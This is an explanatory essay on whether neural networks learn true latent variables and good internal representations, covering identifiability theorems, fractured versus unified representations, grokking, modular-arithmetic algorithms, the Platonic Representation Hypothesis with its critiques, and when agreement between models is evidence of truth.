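Klindt and colleagues tested LeJEPA on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, the angles linearly explained up to 95% of the variation in LeJEPA's codes. When the arm pursued goals instead, the figure never exceeded 50%. The arm and camera were the same, but the arm's movements broke several of the theorem's assumptions. The researchers accept that observations alone can't show whether real latents are Gaussian, but they argue that many important latents are sums of many small influences, and that such sums tend towards a Gaussian.

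A proof that data can reveal the latents may still be useful when its assumptions are slightly violated. Many of these proofs assume that different parts of an observation are independent once we know the latents. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, give the example of a chest X-ray, where the latent is the state of a patient's lung cancer. The disease may affect how deeply the patient breathes in, and breathing affects several regions of the image. Those regions therefore remain related even among patients with the same state of disease.

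If this violation is small enough, a model can provably still recover the latents exactly, up to an invertible transformation. If it is larger, the error has an upper bound that grows with the violation. But the size of the violation is hard to check from images alone, because it depends on how the image is related to the hidden disease state.

### What does a preference for simplicity add?

Locatello and colleagues concluded that to learn the true latent variables, a model needs a bias toward particular solutions, and the data needs matching structure that makes those solutions the true ones. A preference for simplicity can provide the bias, but the structure must already be in the data.

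Some measures of simplicity don't favor any one solution. If the decoder is linear, rotating the latents doesn't change the norm of the decoder's weights, so a preference for a low norm doesn't affect which rotation the model learns.

A preference among representations can single one out when we combine it with another constraint. Suppose two latents are independent and never negative, and each has mean 1 and variance 1. A hidden unit that copies one of them has an average squared activity of 2. A unit that carries their sum, scaled to variance 1, has an average of 3, and one that carries their scaled difference has an average of 1. Two copying units therefore have the same total as a sum unit and a difference unit. But the difference is sometimes negative, and many networks use units that can't output negative numbers. Zhou and Klindt prove, under assumptions like these, that when there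 are as many units as latents, the representation with the lowest average squared activity among those that predict best gives each latent its own unit.

Preferring the fewest links between latent variables and observations can also select a rotation, but which one depends on what we observe. Suppose the temperatures of two rooms vary independently around their usual values, following the same bell curve. If a display shows each room's temperature, there are two links. If it shows the sum and the difference instead, each reading depends on both rooms, which makes four links. Treating the sum and the difference as the latent variables would need only two, so this preference would select them over the room temperatures.

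Zheng and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to the second display, because both rooms affect exactly the same readings. But a learner that sees only the readings can't detect this, because both displays produce two independent bell curves with equal variances. In either case, it would infer that each reading shows a separate latent variable, which is true only of the first display.

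## Can networks that behave alike differ inside?

Networks that compute the same function can work very differently inside, as the two networks for XOR did. A preference for simple functions affects which function a network learns but doesn't determine how the network computes it. Researchers disagree about how often this leads to badly organized representations, especially in large models.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

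Kumar and colleagues compared networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces an image that shows everything the network does. Each hidden unit outputs one number per pixel, so we can draw its activity as an image too. Language models have far too many possible inputs for anyone to do this.

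Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose the ones they liked. The site then made new images by randomly changing the weights of the networks that had generated those images, and sometimes adding units or connections. Over many generations, visitors turned abstract shapes into a skull, a butterfly and an apple, often without planning to.

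Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network as a standard layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to reproduce the same picture. After 100,000 steps, the trained network's image of a skull looked the same as the evolved network's.

The two networks' hidden units look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones. Different units produce the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, many units produce irregular patches of fine detail, and no layer before the output represents the two halves of the skull as mirror images.

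The researchers also changed single weights and redrew the pictures. In the evolved skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple, changing one weight swung the stem around. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. Even when a change altered the size of the trained apple, it also altered the stem.

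### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if the network computes the same thing separately in several places when it could compute it once and reuse it. They call it entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other. They suggest that conventional training tends to produce both faults, and they call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They describe the evolved skull's representation as unified and factored.

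Suppose two networks draw the same picture of a pair of eyes. The first ignores the sign of the horizontal coordinate x and draws an eye wherever the size of x is between 0.4 and 0.6. The second draws one eye where x is between 0.4 and 0.6, and another where x is between −0.6 and −0.4. Changing 0.6 to 0.8 widens both eyes in the first network but only one in the second, so the second network is fractured. The household robot that stored only mixtures of the cup's and knife's positions had an entangled representation, because changing either mixture moved both objects.

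A network might hold well-organized features that are spread across several units, so that no single unit shows them. Kumar and colleagues looked for such features by redrawing the trained skull network's layers along the directions in which their activity varied most. The resulting patterns were slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the evolved ones. Changing many weights at once in random directions also distorted the trained skull, while the evolved skull mostly stayed symmetrical. These checks don't cover every way of combining units. Networks built only from ReLU units had the same faults.

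### A simple function in a complicated network

The two ways of drawing eyes compute the same function, so they have the same sensitivity, frequencies and Kolmogorov complexity. They differ only in how the network arrives at its output, so a bias towards simple functions can't favour one over the other.

The same is true of the prior over functions that Mingard and colleagues measured. The probability P(f) includes every setting of the weights that computes f, orderly or not, so a network can be likely to learn a simple function and also likely to compute it in a complicated way. Sometimes a bias produces both kinds of simplicity, as in Boursier and Flammarion's theorem, where the hidden units turned towards the variable that determined the label. But that result depended on how training changed the units, not just on which function the network learned.

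A preference for small networks might not be enough to produce good representations either. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest description of one skull might not separate the jaw from the rest of the face, because the jaw never moves in the picture. Controlling the jaw separately only becomes useful when someone wants to draw a different skull. They think good representations matter mainly because they make it easier to learn and create new things.

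### How much does the skull show?

The evolved and trained networks developed differently. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything that looked like a face, and later images inherited it. Gradient descent moved directly towards the finished picture. Picbreeder's method also starts with small networks and adds to them gradually. In an earlier study by Woolley and Stanley, the same evolutionary method produced larger networks when it aimed at a fixed picture without human guidance. This suggests that the open-ended search mattered more than the evolutionary method.

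The comparison also favours the evolved networks in one respect. Visitors chose among images made by changing weights, so networks whose images were ruined by small changes were less likely to have descendants. Training by gradient descent applied no such pressure, and it used only one skull. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once and reuse it, or might only produce more fractured networks with lower error. They present the skull as a demonstration that good outputs don't guarantee a good representation, and leave open how far this applies to large models.

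### Rewarding regular activity

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, found a way to make gradient descent produce more orderly representations. They add a second network, called a unified factored organizer, which tries to compress the first network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The first network trains to minimize

error on the task + λ × reconstruction error,

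where λ sets how much the second term counts. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct, so the first network has a reason to produce them. It can't cheat by making its activity weaker, because the researchers rescale the activity before compressing it. The organizer trains only on the activity that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might learn to reproduce irregular patterns instead of pushing the first network to remove them.

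In the best examples, networks trained this way to draw the butterfly had more symmetrical hidden units. But the results varied between training runs, the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, and the researchers judged the improvement by eye.

They therefore also measured the effect on grokking, the long-delayed improvement on new data. The task was division modulo 97, in which x/y is the number z for which y × z leaves a remainder of x when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98. A small Transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. In one ordinary run, it got at least 99% of the training problems right within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 steps to do as well on the other half.

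In grokking, a network learns to solve new problems long after it has fit its training problems. During that delay, its answers to the training problems hardly change, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that regular patterns gradually form inside the network before accuracy on new problems rises. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, usually speeds up grokking. One explanation is that a general solution can give equally confident answers with smaller weights than memorization.

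With weight decay alone, the Transformer took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Attention weights control how much each token draws on the others.

| What the organizer compresses | Trained on the best-reconstructed activity | Trained on all activity | Random and never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
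| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| One hidden unit across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A layer's hidden units on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

The best organizer made grokking about 12 times faster. Without weight decay, the median time to grok fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs with the organizer never succeeded.

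This is good evidence that pressure on a network's internal activity can help it generalize. It is weaker evidence that the organizer must learn what good representations look like, because an untrained, random organizer also helped in some cases. The figures are in training steps and exclude the computation needed to run the second network. Sheppard and colleagues also chose the settings by trial and error and tested only small networks on small problems.

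### Clocks and pizzas

Modular arithmetic is useful for comparing networks because researchers can work out how a network gets its answers. In modular addition, numbers wrap around after a fixed point, as on a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained to add numbers modulo 59 learned two different algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle, representing each number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59.

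The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles. It multiplies coordinates using identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

and gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. Networks repeat the calculation on several circles with different values of w, which makes the right answer stand out from its neighbours.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 7 and 11 all lie on the line through 3 and 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on a 12-hour clock. Doubling the angle of either 3 o'clock or 9 o'clock, measured from 12, gives 6 o'clock, which is the answer. The network can double angles using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for c is then

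|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint is then close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. The network again compensates by using several circles. In one pizza network, one circle alone gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, and three together did so 91.4% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in Transformers with fixed attention and the clock algorithm in those with ordinary attention. As they strengthened the attention, networks switched from pizza to clock. In the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each main circle, and the clock formula about 75%.

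Later work disputes that the clock and pizza networks use two different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of trained networks, including the original two. In both originals, the inputs to a group of hidden units formed the same filled disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. The researchers conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly finds one general method in both. In this method, each group of units responds most strongly to numbers at regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and the groups together single out the answer.

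But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a real difference in networks that received the codes for a and b side by side instead of added together. The first layer of these networks formed a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. Unlike the disc, which is a flattened version of it, the torus records which number came first. All these networks solve the same problem, and they may well use the same general method, but they don't all represent the same information internally.

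Networks that use the same general method can also differ in the details of their units. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three designs, built from different combinations of square and smooth waves, all reach perfect accuracy at modular addition as the number of hidden units grows.

### The same algorithm with more or fewer neurons

Networks that share an algorithm can also differ in how many units (neurons) carry it out. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured this from the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights. The effective number of neurons is

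(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ².

If two out of four neurons have outgoing weights of size 1 and the others have none, this gives 2²/2 = 2.

Researchers trained networks to add modulo 31, with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. With ordinary training, the networks used about 154 effective neurons. When the researchers equalized the size of the training signal each neuron in that layer received, without changing its direction, the number rose to 254. Both versions used the same circle-based algorithm, with test accuracy of 99.8% and 97.6% respectively. Under ordinary training, weight decay shrinks the neurons that receive a weak signal until they do almost nothing. This happens mostly during the delay before grokking, when the network already answers the training examples correctly.

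The networks that used nearly all their neurons performed better after the researchers deleted some at random, but those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their spare neurons. The difference in learning speed supports Kumar and colleagues' view that a network's current answers don't show how well it will learn something new.

### When outputs are almost the same

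Roeder and colleagues proved that models with exactly the same predictions have linearly related last hidden layers, which seemed to limit these differences. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen and colleagues prove that this guarantee can fail completely when the models' predicted probabilities are only almost the same.

In these models, an answer scores highly if its vector, or list of numbers, points in a similar direction to the input's. For example, four answers could be arranged around a circle, with the photographs of each clustered near it. One model could have "cat" next to "dog", while another has the clusters and their answers rearranged so that "cat" is next to "truck". Both models may give "cat" a probability of 99.98% for the same photograph, with their outputs differing only in whether "dog" or "truck" gets most of the remaining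 0.02%.

Making the answer vectors longer pushes that remainder towards zero. The outputs of the two models become almost identical, but the clusters stay where they are. The researchers measured this in a simulated pair of models:

| Length of answer vectors | Difference between outputs (KL divergence) | Similarity of representations (1 = linear match) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
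| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

If each input has only one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to fitting the training data perfectly and still have very different representations. Training does little to correct the tiny probabilities of wrong answers, although those probabilities contain most of the information about how the classes are arranged. Language models may have the same problem, since only a few next words are plausible in many contexts.

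The researchers saw similar swaps in real networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one training run, trucks lay between cars and ships in the network's last hidden layer, and in another they lay between cars and horses. The two networks had nearly equal test error, but their output probabilities differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The last hidden layer of each network also had only two units, which makes it hard to keep every similar pair of classes together. The example therefore shows that equally good networks can differ inside, but not that networks with almost identical outputs often do.

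The researchers defined a stricter measure of the difference between two models' outputs, which also counts differences between very small probabilities. If two models are close enough by this measure, their representations must be similar. In tests on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. But the guarantee was too loose to apply to the CIFAR-10 networks.

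### Are large models fractured?

The evidence from language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three tries but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used different methods for different objects. GPT-4 gets such questions right, which could mean either that it has one general method or that it has learned more special cases. Kumar and colleagues also cite research that found Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule of thumb for adding numbers near 40 and 50.

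*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have good representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones elsewhere, but they haven't tested this.

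Researchers also disagree about how orderly individual neurons are. A neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that fractured and entangled representations cause this mixing. But Sheppard and colleagues mention Nick Cammarata's 2026 suggestion that networks' representations are easier to understand than researchers originally thought. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work inside, similarly describes a model's layers of hidden units as already fairly tractable. Sheppard and colleagues also cite studies by Goodfire, Anthropic and others that found regular structures in language models' activity for counting, days of the week and colours, which they take as a sign that the models have learned good representations of those topics.

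If a model's neurons are easy to understand one at a time, that suggests the model isn't badly entangled, but it could still be fractured. In the example of the eyes, one unit draws the left eye and another draws the right, so each has a clear function, but the network still computes the same shape twice. To find out whether a large model does this, researchers have to compare neurons with one another and see what happens across related tasks, as in the study of Llama.

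### Why a readable representation can be wrong

Sheppard and colleagues argue that research on the insides of networks mostly describes representations without evaluating them. If researchers assume that a successful network must have good representations, they may blame their tools when they can't understand the network. The cause may instead be that the network has learned a jumble of special rules. But Sheppard and colleagues also warn that a representation can be hard for people to understand and still be good.

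Being easy to understand doesn't make a representation correct either. On the control panel, a hidden unit that copies the pilot light is as easy to read as one that copies the switch, but only the switch makes the motor run. A network that sorts birds by their backgrounds might have a clear unit for water. An organizer wouldn't necessarily correct such mistakes, because it rewards activity that is easy to compress. The pilot light and the switch always agree during training, so units that copy them have the same activity, and the organizer rewards both equally.

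## Does agreement between models show that they have found the truth?

Agreement between models is good evidence of truth only if the models could have made different mistakes. A tidy representation in one network may still be mistaken, so some researchers compare many networks. If networks with different designs and data form similar representations, it may be because they have all learned the structure of the same world. But models may also agree because they share data, a design or a bias.

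### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even if they have different training goals and learn from different kinds of data. They named this idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the world that produces them.

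Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs each one represents as similar. They can't compare the networks unit by unit, because unit 5 in one need not correspond to unit 5 in the other. Huh and colleagues gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision model placed closest to it, and the ten other captions that the language model placed closest to its caption. If three of the ten match, that picture scores 0.3. The score for a pair of models is the average over all pictures.

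Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while weaker models varied more. The language models that predicted text best also matched the vision models best. But the scores between language and vision models only reached 0.16, or about 1.6 matching neighbours out of ten. Chance gives about 0.01 on the 1,024 pictures they used. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

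They suggest three causes of convergence:

- Training on many tasks leaves fewer workable representations, because one that is good enough for naming dog breeds may be useless for judging distances.
- If a best representation exists, large models are more likely to reach it, because they can compute more functions.
- Deep networks prefer simple functions, and Huh and colleagues think this preference grows with size. It would stop a large model from using its spare capacity on an overcomplicated solution of its own.

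The argument from simplicity is the weakest, because networks can compute the same simple function with very different representations, as the two that drew the same skull did. A shared bias toward simplicity can also lead networks to the same mistake, as it did in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

### What would the models converge on?

Huh and colleagues describe an idealized world in which convergence follows mathematically. It consists of a sequence of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one sentence that no other event shares. One model is trained only on the pictures. It learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. It gives each picture a list of numbers, f(a), and scores a pair by f(a)·f(b), the sum of the products of matching entries.

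The best score depends on how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose 10% of events are cars and 20% are roads. By chance, 2% of nearby pairs would be a car followed by a road. If the real figure is 8%, the ratio is 4. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

With logarithms to base 2, the car and the road have a PMI of 2. Under mild conditions, the trained learner satisfies

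f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + a constant.

A second learner sees only the sentences. Because each sentence stands for exactly one event, two sentences occur together as often as the two matching pictures do, so the second learner arrives at the same similarities as the first. Huh and colleagues found something like this with real colours. They arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and again by how often their names occur together in text. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and close to the way people perceive colours.

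These learners share a record of which things occur together, which is a fact about the data-generating process but leaves out a lot. PMI(a, b) always equals PMI(b, a), so it can't show whether the switch on the control panel lights the bulb or the bulb moves the switch. The derivation also fails when pictures and sentences carry different information. For example, it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture.

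### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can seem more alike just because they are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. A wider model describes each input with more numbers, and if there are many more numbers than inputs, some measures give even unrelated representations a high score. A deeper model has more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs that could match by chance, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

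To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times so they no longer matched their pictures, and each time repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. The corrected score is above zero only if the real score is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly the models' similarity was correlated with the ability of the language model:

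| Measure of similarity | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all similarities at once | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which compares overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Better models agreed more on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. They see this as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it.

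The correction may have removed some real convergence. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the correction depends on the highest chance score among all pairs of layers. For CKA, chance scores are highest in layers whose activity varies in many directions, which may not be the layers where the models match best. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

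They also proved, for a simplified model, that two learners with different training goals can rank all distances in the same order but stretch them differently. The distances in two networks can therefore differ even if the networks have learned the same things about the world.

### From a thousand pictures to millions

The original test used so few pictures that two models could agree on nearest neighbours for lack of closer matches. If a collection contains only two cars, each will be the other's nearest neighbour in both models. In a collection with thousands of cars, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model may be one photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be one whose caption mentions the same make.

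Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *Back into Plato's Cave* when they enlarged the collection. With ten neighbours, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. When they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the score for vision and language stayed stable. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to this change of scale, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer together. Koepke and colleagues agree that the test becomes finer, and they value this because the finer test shows that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently.

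Longer captions improved agreement between language and vision models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Agreement was then still well below the level that two vision models reach with each other. The tendency of more capable language models to match vision models better also weakened. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models matched vision models less well than the original trend predicted. The trend partly continued when the tests were closer to predicting text.

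Koepke and colleagues compare vision and language models to animals that live in different perceptual worlds, as the biologist Jakob von Uexküll described them. A tick perceives mostly warmth, and a bat mostly echoes.

Phillip Isola, the original paper's senior author, defended its approach in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* in January 2026, before these tests appeared. He said that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals" and that commonalities explain more than differences do. Alexei Efros, one of the researchers behind the larger test and a former adviser to three of the original paper's four authors, replied that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Isola and his co-authors had anticipated part of the problem in their paper, suggesting that agreement can't exceed what the information shared by pictures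 and text allows, but they left open whether this limit matters in practice.

### New evidence for convergence

Vision and language models may disagree partly because of how language models are trained. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that joint-embedding models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to one rotation, if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene. Ordinary language models learn from parts of a single document instead. In the paper's experiments, a text model trained on pairs of descriptions needed 42 times fewer examples to match a vision model equally well. With 109 million weights, it matched vision models better than language models with up to 72 billion did.

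The theorem assumes an idealized world, and the experiment has a weakness in its training text. According to *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, most of that text came from an automatic captioner built on CLIP, a model that had learned to match images with text. The text model may therefore have learned some of CLIP's way of organizing images from the captions.

In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model can use another's representation. They took one model's internal state at the word "France" and rotated and rescaled it. They then gave a second model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its state at "Germany" with the transformed state. When this worked, the second model answered "Paris". Across 12 models, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when they used the second model's own state for "France".

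The swap is stronger evidence of a shared code than a similarity score, because the second model uses what it receives. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) treats the result as support for the whole hypothesis. But language models learn from much the same human writing. If that writing had consistently named Lyon as the capital of France, the swap could have transferred "Lyon" just as well.

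### Agreement among models that are wrong

Models of matter show that networks can agree most on the inputs they have learned least about. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in the training data, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to the best model's. The weaker models' representations differed from one another, and models with the same training data had more similar representations than models with the same architecture.

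The researchers then tested the models on large molecules very different from most of their training data. Nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. The overall structure of the representations matched more closely than before, although their nearest neighbours matched less. The representations now grouped by the models' architecture instead of their training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto a shared representation that lacked important chemical information.

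A shared training method can produce agreement too. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang study a type of deep linear network. Two such networks trained with stochastic gradient descent end up with the same representation, up to a rotation, even if they differ in size and training data. Most solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this property, so the agreement depends on which solutions the training method favors, not on the data alone. Even without such a preference, models that make identical predictions can have linearly related last hidden layers, whether or not the predictions are true.

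In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Hebart (2026) reports that the features that recurred across 162 vision models were easier to interpret, and that models with more of them better predicted people's judgements of similarity. Differences in architecture, training goal, data, size and performance did not explain which features recurred, which makes it less likely that the agreement comes from one particular architecture or data set. But this doesn't rule out causes that all the models share, such as people's habits in choosing what to photograph.

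Agreement also doesn't establish what the models represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs, but also to horses in poor light. It might represent "dog" and be wrong about the horses, or it might represent "dog or dimly lit horse" and be right about both. If a second model has a matching state, the same question applies to both models. Landau and Keren argue that to answer it, we need to know how the rest of the model uses the state, which similarity scores don't measure.

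### A shared world or a shared practice?

*Reality and Practice*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, accepts that models converge but rejects the Platonic explanation. It points out that the mathematics of the hypothesis concerns only relations. Researchers compare models by how similar each one's representations of different inputs are to one another, and the idealized learners converge on a statistic about which observations occur together. Neither the comparison nor the statistic requires an ideal form of "dog" for the models to discover.

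The paper's alternative comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. He observed that the things we call games share no single feature, only overlapping resemblances. On this view, categories are useful ways to compress experience. Pictures and sentences match because people photograph and describe what matters in their shared activities, within the limits of physics. As these activities change, the representation that models converge on would change too. A model trained on pictures and text from 1950 would place "telephone" near "wall" and "cord", not near "camera".

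Isola thinks vision and language models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". The relational reading is partly compatible with this, since it includes physical limits on human practice. Facts about what occurs together are also real, even if they depend partly on what people do. The original paper may not be committed to more than that, since it allows an "event" to be just a label for observations, with no further physical meaning. According to *some thoughts on the platonic representation*, one of its authors has explained that the name refers to Plato's cave and was not an attempt to "advocate wholesale, unelaborated Platonism".

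The two views differ on what should happen as data move away from human concerns. If practice produces much of the agreement, models of things that people rarely photograph or discuss should agree less. If the structure of the world produces it, these models should still agree, provided that they have enough information.

### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a more precise reason to expect convergence. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a small number of variables can summarize the physical world, and that many kinds of mind will discover roughly the same ones. In a gas, for instance, it quickly becomes impossible to track individual molecules, but we can still predict a lot about the gas from its total energy, its volume and the number of molecules.

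Wentworth calls a variable a natural latent if it explains everything that different parts of the data have in common and can be estimated well from any one part. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 20,000 times. Once we know the coin's bias, meaning how strongly it favours heads, seeing the first 10,000 tosses doesn't help us predict the rest. We can also estimate the bias well from either half alone.

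If both conditions hold exactly, any other variable that explains what the halves have in common must contain the natural latent. Call the natural latent N and the other variable M. We can calculate N from either half and always get the same result. Once we know M, the halves are independent, so the two results are independent too. Independent results that are always equal cannot vary, so M determines N. If two learners agree on the probabilities of the observations but explain them in different ways, both explanations must therefore contain N.

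This argument gives a reason to expect agreement, but it doesn't show that the important variables in the world are natural latents. The argument also depends on what the learners observe. On the control panel, we can treat the switch and the pilot light as the two halves. They always matched during training, so their common value meets both conditions, and every learner that explains the match should contain it. But a learner can't tell from that value whether the switch or the light makes the motor run.

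A defender can answer that real objects leave many more than two traces. A cup, for example, affects its image, its shadow, its reflection and the sound it makes on a table. On this view, varied data would eliminate most accidental matches. A sceptic can reply that even varied data come from instruments that people designed and pointed at things they chose.

### Does usefulness lead to truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours useful perceptions over true ones. For example, some animals might need ponds with 26 to 75 units of water, because they go thirsty with less and drown in more. Ponds are equally likely to hold any amount from 1 to 100 units, and the animals see each pond as either red or green. One kind sees red for 50 units or less and green for more, which keeps the amounts in their true order. The other sees green for 26 to 75 units and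 red for everything else.

The second kind can get a suitable pond 75% of the time when choosing between two. The first kind gets one only 50% of the time, no better than choosing at random, because half of the red ponds and half of the green ponds are suitable. Hoffman and colleagues found in evolutionary simulations that perceptions tuned to usefulness can drive out truthful ones. Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide how the machine works. If training selects networks for usefulness in the same way, they might all converge on the same useful but untruthful representations.

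The best reply is that most animals have more than one goal. Suppose an animal also wants to wade across ponds with 50 units or less. To do well at both tasks, it needs to distinguish four ranges: 1–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–100. Each new goal with different limits adds another division, so the animal's categories get closer to the actual amounts. In simulations from 2022, Marlene Berke and colleagues found that the difference between useful and truthful perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

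Huh and colleagues' argument from many tasks has the same logic. It gives some reason to expect general-purpose models to represent the world more accurately than narrow ones. But training on many tasks pushes a model to learn only the distinctions that affect at least one of them. Adding a thousand tasks won't help a network tell the switch from the pilot light if none of them requires that distinction.

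### When does agreement count as evidence?

Agreement is strong evidence when the models' errors are independent. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right about 98.8% of the time when they agree.

Now suppose that on 5% of questions, a flaw in the shared training data makes every model wrong. On the rest, each model independently makes a mistake 5% of the time. Each model is still right about 90% of the time, but agreement is worth much less:

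| Number of models, all in agreement | Chance they are right, independent errors | Chance they are right, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 94.2% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 93.6% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 87.2% |

If misleading data can lead every model to the same wrong answer, perfect agreement among twenty models is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between two. Misleading data make all twenty agree every time, while with other data at least one of them usually makes a mistake and breaks the agreement. Complete agreement among many imperfect models is therefore a reason to look for a common cause, as it was with the large molecules.

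Real models fall between these cases, and each difference between two models rules out only some explanations for their agreement. If two networks with different random starting weights agree, the starting weights probably aren't the reason, but the training data still could be. Agreement between models trained on different data is better evidence, and agreement between vision and language models is better still. Even then, the models' errors aren't fully independent, because people usually write captions for pictures they have seen and choose which pictures to publish.

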